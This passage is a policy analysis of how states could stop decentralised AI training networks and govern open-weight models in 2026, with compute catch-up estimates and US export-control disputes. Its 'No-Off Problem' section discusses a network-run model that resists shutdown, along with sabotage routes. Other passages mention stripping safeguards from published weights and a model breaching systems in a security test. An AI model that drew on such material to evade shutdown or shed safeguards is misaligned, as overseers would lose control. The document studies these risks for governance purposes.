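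Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running, and that any holder's sale would affect payments in the same way. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a chat channel. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the group of three.

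Both men had money at stake. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, and BlockEden.xyz says that the Covenant team sold $10 million worth of it when they left. The accounts conflict on how much Steeves could do alone, but a state wouldn't need to settle that. If three named people can change the network's software, a court with jurisdiction over them can direct its orders to them. Bittensor had once planned to spread some of this power. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that token holders were to elect the team that manages each subnet's settings, but Bittensor postponed this so that subnet owners would have more control in the early stages. After the split, Steeves proposed reviving the plan.

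The quarrel also showed what happened when a network lost its main developer. Subnet 3 was running again within two weeks under a new name, Teutonic, and TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* credits Steeves himself with the relaunch. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* listed targets of one billion parameters in the first week, 30 billion in a month and eventually a trillion. The model the subnet produced in August had 8.6 billion parameters.

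It was nevertheless a better model than its predecessor. Its public download page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports 75.3% on MMLU and an average of 62.3% over 11 tests, compared with an average of 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The training method was also new. Participants worked separately, each downloading the current best model, training it further in private and submitting the result as a challenger. An evaluator ran both models on the same text, and the challenger became the new best model if its predictions were better by a set margin. The contest ran for 70 days, and the best model was replaced 203 times.

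This relay needs no synchronisation, so slow connections hardly matter. It also makes a compute threshold difficult to apply, because participants chose their own hardware and training time and the published account doesn't give the total compute. Every winner could have stayed below a treaty's limit while the chain as a whole exceeded it. The relay still had a centre of sorts, because somebody ran the evaluator, fixed the model's design and adjusted the mix of text on which the challengers competed.

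### The No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers a future model that a large network has trained and continues to run. If the model were in a company's data centres, a few people could shut it down by cutting the power. In a network, it keeps working as long as enough machines to hold it remain online. To stop it, the participants would all have to withdraw within a short time, and the more money the model earned, the less they would want to. New participants could also replace those who left. Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach his company is pursuing.

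Long suggests that outsiders who thought a training run dangerous could stop it in an emergency by joining in large numbers and submitting bad corrections until they ruined the model. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the network checked contributions imperfectly. If a network could verify all work efficiently and almost perfectly, Long thinks the only remaining option might be physical, such as disrupting the communications infrastructure.

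Neither of the 2026 runs was close to that situation. Covenant's validator and Pluralis's Authorizer would both have made sabotage harder, but each was a service with an operator whom a government could have gone to instead. The brake that Long describes would matter only for a network that could check work without such a service.

Long nevertheless argues that open protocols reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies now race one another and cut corners on safety, he says, but cooperation could become the better strategy if a network pooled more computing power than any company has. Everyone could see what data and methods went into the model, and nobody could take it and remove its safeguards, because no participant would hold all the weights. He adds that smaller countries could own a share of a leading model without paying for all of it.

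The networks of 2026 partly support Long's case. Pluralis, his own company, named its dataset and published its settings in detail, so his point about openness holds for that run. It does not hold for Teutonic-I, whose page does not identify the 12 datasets used in the contest or document any safety training. Covenant and Teutonic also released their weights for anyone to download and modify. Much of Long's case rests on protection against extraction, a further technique that Avraham and colleagues present as an extension of their system. As for the race, Bittensor's promoters were soon advertising how fast they would reach a trillion parameters.

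If nobody can extract a copy of a model from the network that trained it, the model depends on that network to run, so governments could in principle shut it down by disconnecting enough machines. A model that anyone can download will outlive the network, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running it for large numbers of users still takes specialised chips, usually in big data centres, where governments can intervene. Governments would lose that opportunity too if a network both trained and ran its models on scattered machines.

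### What a government could order to stop

Training of Pluralis-8B would have been easy to halt. An order to one company to switch off its machines would have removed the model's first and last stages and stopped training immediately. The contributors would have held only fragments of the model's middle. To restart, they would have needed someone else to supply the missing stages, and without the saved copies in Pluralis's cloud storage they would have had to start from nothing.

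Stopping Covenant-72B would have taken more effort. An order to Covenant AI would have removed the people who steered the run, and an order to Cloudflare would have cut off the exchange of messages. Either order would probably have interrupted training. But each participant held a full copy of the model and the method was public, so a group in another country could have set up a new validator, rented storage from another supplier and carried on from the last round. To prevent this, governments would have had to act together or reach the participants before they reorganised.

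Money may be a more lasting constraint than any of these services. Long argues that volunteers alone will never assemble enough computing power to train a frontier model, so a network has to pay its participants. Covenant's participants ran servers with eight expensive chips each, and few people would do that for months without a reward. A state that couldn't find the participants might still ban exchanges under its jurisdiction from trading the token. It could also pressure investors in the companies that write the software. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent of these start-ups had raised about $145 million in venture capital.

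Developers could try to replace each of these parts, but so far the replacements have had drawbacks. If contributors took over the averaging from Pluralis, a single departure in the middle of a round would leave part of the model without its update. Pluralis had already spread its directory of machines across the network, and lookups took nine or ten times as long when outsiders joined. Admission is the hardest part to hand over. An open network has to keep out saboteurs and people who claim rewards for work they haven't done, and Long wrote in 2024 that no effective method existed for proving that a participant had computed its corrections properly. Identical chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, which makes honest work hard to tell from careful cheating. Participants could instead put down a deposit that they lose if a spot check finds bad work, but somebody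 still has to do the checking.

If developers solved all of these problems, the machines would find one another, check one another's work and share out the averaging without a central company. A government could order its own residents to leave, but the training run would continue with everyone else. Specific people would still have to write the software, choose the data and persuade the first few dozen contributors to join first. A state that knew about the project would have its best chance of stopping it during those early months, before the network could run without its founders.

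## How capable a model independent developers can build

If governments lost control of a training network, the consequences would depend largely on how capable its models could become. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares decentralised training networks with the frontier and examines how long the gap will last.

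The largest models trained over the internet at the time were INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and an earlier Pluralis model with eight billion parameters. Their training had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 had used about 1,000 times as much. But Epoch AI calculates that the compute of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, or 600,000-fold in total, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year.

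Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to end this growth. INTELLECT-1 used only two methods of saving bandwidth, and heavier compression would in theory have allowed a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in step with the model's size, so training the larger model would take about 64 times the compute.

Splitting training among more participants lowers the model's quality. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase does the same harm, using 10,000 participants (about 8 to the power 4.4) is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5 to the power 4.4, or about six. This is a long extrapolation, since Covenant-72B had about 17 participants at a time and Pluralis-8B about 60.

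### Folding@home and Bitcoin as ceilings

Epoch AI doubts instead that the networks can gather enough chips, and it uses two older projects to estimate how many they might get. One is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate the movement of proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, that comes to:

(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

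This is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, frontier models in 2023 and 2024. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different workload from protein simulation, so the figure is only a rough guide to the scale volunteers could reach.

The other project is Bitcoin, which pays its participants. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's machines and buildings at about $30 billion. The machines are useless for training AI, but the same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute of Grok 4. To reach that scale, an AI network would have to attract as much investment as Bitcoin has built up since 2009.

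Together the two comparisons leave room for runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this would allow rapid growth to continue for three to six years. But at the full rate of 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. By then a frontier growing fivefold a year would have reached nearly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 16 times the Bitcoin ceiling. Epoch AI's conclusion that networks are unlikely to catch up this decade therefore holds on either estimate of how long the growth could last. It still expects them not to trail very far behind, and warns that any rule enforced through large data centres will not reach models small enough for a network to train.

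### The gap at the end of 2026

Publicly available figures show no larger training run in 2026 than the previous records, either for decentralised training or overall. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, was slightly smaller than the largest decentralised run in Epoch AI's comparison, and Pluralis-8B was smaller still. Teutonic-I's compute is unknown. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, the same gap as a year earlier.

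Frontier companies publish little about their training, so the true gap could be wider. Their hardware has grown, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about five times the size of the largest a year earlier.

But the gap may also be narrower than the Grok 4 figure suggests. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Those models used at most about 200 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models could still have used more, since Anthropic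 said only "most". He guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a run planned for January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The independent developer known to have used the most compute is Marin, which is not one of the networks. Its largest run used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a two-hundredth of Grok 4's total and a fortieth of 10²⁶. So for now, a government could easily stop the independent developer known to be closest to the frontier.

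### How long catching up would take

Suppose the frontier uses G times as much compute as the small developers, whose compute grows by a factor s each year while the frontier's grows by a factor f. After t years the gap is G × (f/s)ᵗ. The small developers catch up when this falls to one, which gives:

years = ln(gap) / ln(relative growth)

Relative growth is s divided by f, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the gap starts at 1,000-fold, s is 20 and f is 5, the gap closes in ln(1,000) / ln(4), or 5.0, years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000-fold.

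An agreement might stop the large developers without stopping the small ones. In that case f is one, and the relative growth equals the small developers' growth. The table shows how many years the small developers would need to reach the level at which the large ones stopped.

| Small developers' yearly growth | 1,000-fold gap (Covenant-72B to Grok 4) | 200-fold gap (Marin to Grok 4) | 40-fold gap (Marin to 10²⁶ FLOP) |
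|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4.5-fold | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 17 | 13 | 9 |

The growth rate matters much more than the exact gap. If the gap were 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, developers growing threefold a year would need only about two more years to close it. If the gap stayed at 1,000-fold but their growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, they would need almost 11 more years.

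Small developers growing 20-fold a year would reach today's frontier level in 2.3 years whether or not the large companies halted. If the companies kept going, they would be well ahead by then, and developers growing at 1.5-fold or threefold a year would never catch them. After a halt, small developers' models would eventually be the most capable in the world, and a government that had promised to hold AI at a certain level would have broken its promise.

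### Which growth would survive controls on chips

Twentyfold growth requires adding many more chips every year. If each of Covenant's 17 or so participants had the expected eight B200s, the network had the computing power of about 300 H100s. A network a thousand times as powerful would match about 300,000 H100s, roughly the size of the largest data centres in Epoch AI's 2025 study but only 2% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so many of those chips are outside the frontier companies. If those developers halted, some of their chips might also become available to rent, unless the agreement dealt with those chips.

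The chips exist, but a register would make them harder to recruit. Under MIRI's draft treaty, clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would not have to be registered. A network that used only these clusters would need at least 18,750 of them to reach 300,000 H100-equivalents, and several times more to make up for the loss of quality. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, as Kryś and colleagues note, so recruiting that many participants is possible. But a Folding@home volunteer could help with an ordinary home computer, whereas 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars. If states enforced the register, 20-fold annual growth would probably end within two years, because the network would have to grow from about 375 full-sized unregistered clusters to 7,500 in the second year.

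The 1.5-fold rate is close to the rate at which chips improve. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If a university with a constant budget regularly replaced its chips, its computing power would grow at about that rate. A limit on its total computing power or a ban on selling new chips would prevent this growth, but a limit on the number of chips it could own would not.

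Developers can also get more compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A developer who trains for a year instead of three months gets four times the compute, without a purchase that might alert an inspector, but can't repeat that fourfold increase every year.

Chip controls would do least to slow growth that comes from better training methods. A lab that gets the same result with a third of the computation moves as far towards a frozen frontier as a lab that triples its hardware. The two kinds of growth multiply, so a lab whose chips improve 1.5-fold and whose methods improve threefold each year is in the 4.5-fold row of the table.

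### How fast training methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis in which Epoch AI compared 231 language models by size and by how well they predicted text. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, equivalent to a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

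Several newer estimates are close to this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold a year, by tracking the fall in the price of running open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI study paid for by Google DeepMind, placed many tests on a single scale and found progress that was faster than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

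MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a far higher figure using a different measure. For each level of capability, it compares successive models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and calculates how quickly the compute required fell. Averaged across levels, it fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. At that rate, developers would close a 1,000-fold gap in 1.7 years without buying another chip.

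MIRI's question is the right one for a treaty that halts frontier AI development, because small developers would be trying to reproduce what someone had already done. They would have advantages that the pioneers lacked, such as knowing that the goal was achievable and being able to train on the answers of stronger models. But the estimate is fragile, because the weights for its average were chosen subjectively and the method works only for models whose training compute Epoch AI has been able to estimate. A high figure also supports MIRI's case for restricting research.

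How long a compute threshold can limit capability depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. A developer using exactly the 10²⁴ FLOP allowed by a cap would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency to match what Grok 4's developers got from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1.5 years if it improves 60-fold a year.

Data from inside the frontier companies suggests that progress may have sped up. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, analysed the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital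 reported that METR's range for the speed-up was four to ten times, but measures of capability didn't accelerate to match.

This doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is now improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should slow once the backlog is used up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

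Drafters of an agreement could reasonably plan for at least threefold a year and treat 60-fold as a serious possibility. METR's analysis is a reason not to rely on the low end, but it doesn't include a new figure for independent developers, who lack OpenAI's unpublished methods.

### Equal compute, unequal models

A small developer with as much compute as the leading companies might still build weaker models. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's methods weren't as good as its rivals'. If a company with one of the world's largest data centres can have this problem, a volunteer project could too.

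Some methods also help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network for each token. In its example, the technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. A university that adopts a frontier company's method may therefore gain much less from it than the company did.

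Most of the recent difference between models with similar compute comes from what developers do after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect these gains. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reported that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140, although test conditions varied.

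Reinforcement learning took only a small share of training compute at first, so companies could expand it with little extra compute. Epoch AI says this is why GPT-5 became the best model of its time with less training compute than GPT-4.5. A treaty can't easily limit such gains by counting FLOP, and small developers can copy the approach if they have a good model to start from.

Training over the internet seems to reduce a model's capability less than these differences in method do. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch's own index, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that Alibaba trained conventionally around the same time with a similar amount of compute.

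### Starting from someone else's model

The catch-up times above are for developers who train a model from scratch. Most individuals instead fine-tune an open-weight model, so they benefit from the compute someone else has already used to train it.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Marin's 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text for one person to collect. The work takes:

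6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Eight rented H100s running at half of peak speed would finish the hobbyist's additional training in about 80 minutes. Training the original Marin model took roughly 60,000 times as much compute, and training Grok 4 took tens of millions of times as much. The hobbyist would still have a model with nearly all of Marin's abilities, plus whatever it learned from the new text.

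Networks can also do reinforcement learning, which suits them better than pretraining. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do alone. The machines can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so a slow connection does little harm. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

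Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, the model it started from, though they can't tell whether decentralisation or wider problems with reinforcement learning caused this. QwQ-32B was already a reasoning model, so Alibaba had probably made the easiest gains. INTELLECT-2 is only one attempt, but it suggests that independent developers can't count on raising the general ability of a model that a strong company has finished. They are more likely to succeed in adapting it to a narrower purpose.

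On the day of a halt, the most capable model available to an individual would be roughly the best one whose weights anyone had published. If that model was close to the frontier, the individual would have almost no catching up to do. MIRI's separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on modifying existing models would hardly affect an individual with eight H100s, who would need more than nine months to reach it.

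## Published model weights and what a state can still control

A state has far more power over a model before its developer publishes the weights than afterwards. Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Outside developers had tried the model before the upload, but Moonshot still controlled the weights. Until the upload, the Chinese government could have stopped publication with an order to one company, but the same order would have achieved very little a day later.

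| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | The developer and perhaps its cloud supplier | Anyone who has downloaded them, in any country |
| What officials can find out | Who the developer is and, if they test the model, what it can do | Roughly how often people download it, but not who uses it or for what |
| What an order can achieve | Stop, delay or set conditions on the release | Remove copies from websites and cloud services in the country |
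| Which safeguards apply | The developer's | Whatever each user leaves in place |
| What a state can credibly promise | That a particular developer won't release a particular model | That companies in the country won't host the model or run it for customers |

The middle column applies only if officials know a release is coming. They usually would for a model as large as Kimi K3, but a hobbyist's modified version may be online before any official has heard of it.

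### Why a release is final

Alibaba's Qwen models show how far published weights can spread. Cheung and Wang report that developers have put more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen. Rio de Janeiro's city government did the same in June 2026, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to withdraw Qwen, Singapore and Rio would still have their models, and China couldn't make promises to other governments about either model.

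Publication also weakens a model's safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that keeps the weights can also filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of these checks and can train it further until it stops refusing. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this takes only minutes in some cases. He points out that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, but they have to do this through the company's own service, where it has some chance of noticing. Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive a release, and Anthropic mentions promising work with the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

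MacCarthy nevertheless thinks a government could enforce a ban on a dangerous published model. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. He quotes the AI writer Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, knowing that some people will get them anyway. Under a ban, the model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies wouldn't use it.

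Both men could be right, because they are discussing different aims. A ban could greatly reduce the number of users, which would help if the danger grows with use. It would do much less to stop a few determined people, who need only one copy and can download it from a server abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the real gap and thinks only cooperation with other countries, above all China, could close it.

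### How far open models trail closed ones

Letting people keep published models weakens an agreement only a little if those models are far behind the frontier, but a great deal if they are close to it. Analysts usually measure the gap by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on a set of tests, then counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

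Estimates from the second half of 2026 place open-weight models about three to seven months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January on its own general index. Its October study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity alone.

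Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. A general index averages many skills, so an open-weight model can do well on it while being weaker at the skills that worry governments most. Whether the test questions are public also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analysing 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises their models' scores without making the models more capable. If the makers of open-weight models do this more than the closed companies, the public tests understate the gap.

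The measured lag also depends on timing, because it is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* records its widest gap, nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The LessWrong analysis finds the smallest gap only a month later, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that analysts can test. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

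A lag of a few months is small next to the gaps in training compute between independent developers and the frontier. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and training methods improve threefold, their combined effect grows about 15-fold a year. The growth over a four-month lag is then:

15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

An eight-month lag is equivalent to about a sixfold gap in compute, whereas Marin was trained with 1/200 as much compute as Grok 4. The comparison is rough because it leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning, but it suggests that someone who downloads the best published weights starts much closer to the frontier than anyone who trains a model independently.

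The lag also depends on what an agreement prohibits. If states halted new training but allowed publication, a company could still release the weights of its best existing model, and the lag would disappear immediately. A treaty meant to keep independent developers well behind the frontier would therefore need to restrict release as well as training.

### Running a large model still takes chips

Having the weights isn't the same as being able to use them widely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the risk consultancy AKE Group. At four bits each, a common way to compress a model for use, they take up:

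(2.8 × 10¹²) × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. This is slightly more than the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. Buying that many chips would cost over half a million dollars at 2025 prices. An organisation running the model on thousands of tasks at once would need many more.

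A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's largest models changes little, partly because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States has that computing power, he argued, but it already has better models. Zhipu has an interest in this view because it publishes weights itself, but the arithmetic supports his argument about large-scale use.

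The argument is weaker for harms that need only one copy of the model. Someone looking for a flaw in a hospital's software could rent 18 chips for an afternoon, probably for a few hundred dollars. They could also run a large model slowly on cheaper hardware, or a smaller one on a home graphics card. A government could require cloud companies to check who rents their chips and to refuse to run certain models. This would catch large operations more reliably than small ones, and it wouldn't affect someone who already owned the hardware.

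### The American dispute of 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political fight in Washington. Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models, partly because they accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the options the administration was considering in July included limits on government purchases and official security warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively have blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence.

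Within days, American companies including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face had objected to a ban in an open letter with more than 20 other signatories, and OpenAI added its name soon after, according to the think tank CEPA. The signatories warned that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). They argued that every major lab uses distillation and that the government should deal with any real theft through targeted legal and commercial rules. Several of them profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts the files.

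Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its own business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for one. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He noted that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

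Amodei and the signatories disagree most sharply about who benefits from wide access. The signatories argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. He would decide the question by testing models before release.

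The effect of such tests on open models depends on whether examiners remove the safeguards first. If they test a model as released, an open model could pass and become dangerous a day later, once someone removes its safeguards. If they remove the safeguards from open models before testing, the same model could fail with open weights and pass with closed ones. Compulsory testing could then amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, even though nobody had called for one. Anthropic, which sells closed models, would gain from that. This is a reason to examine the test rules closely, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the risk.

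In August the administration left open-weight models out of its new voluntary review of frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption covered models from American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese models as well. He attributes it to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, and thinks it went too far. He notes that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although the closed version 1.1 had got into an outside company's systems during a security test. He thinks Meta's plan to give the new model away is no reason to excuse it from review.

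The exemption is also odd because open models are the ones for which a review after release comes too late.

Most of the proposed restrictions on Chinese models were not adopted. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. The measures Zhou describes are bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, because such edits had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning. None of these measures prevents an American hobbyist from downloading Kimi K3.

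### What export controls can reach

Export controls are the main legal tool the United States has for keeping technology from foreigners, but they work badly on anything the public already has. The rules treat technology as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and published technology is generally exempt. A developer that uploads its weights to Hugging Face for anyone to copy therefore removes them from export control.

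The Biden administration kept this exemption when it tried to control weights directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere. Officials left open models out because they judged that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identified an unwelcome incentive for foreign developers to publish their weights, because the rule also covered advanced models they trained on American-controlled hardware unless the weights were public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced it.

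In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government had lifted the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The order was clumsy, but it took effect at once because one company held the weights.

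Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. Lawfare presents this as a response to Washington, though only the timing and advertising could have been, since Z.ai couldn't have trained the model in a day. A customer who had just lost access to Fable 5 had a reason to prefer weights that no government could switch off. A state that uses its power over closed models therefore risks driving such customers to published weights.

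Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are the clearest example, because a government can stop a shipment of hardware even when it can't stop a download. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Such controls can slow the training of the next model and limit how widely people run the current one, but they can't withdraw weights that have already been published.

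Some critics oppose any export controls on open models. Just Security, another American legal publication, has argued that such controls would let some models through, hinder innovation and reduce American influence. It prefers assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable form of release. The decision would then come before release, while a state still has control, but somebody would need legal power to make a developer wait for the assessment.

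### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, a law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official approval before someone may speak. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s case about encryption.

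As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The US government classed encryption software as a controlled export and said he needed a licence, even to put the code on the internet. He sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour by two votes to one.

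The judges held that source code could be speech because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely to one another. They then found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals within the agency and allowed no court review. They didn't rule out every possible licence for encryption code.

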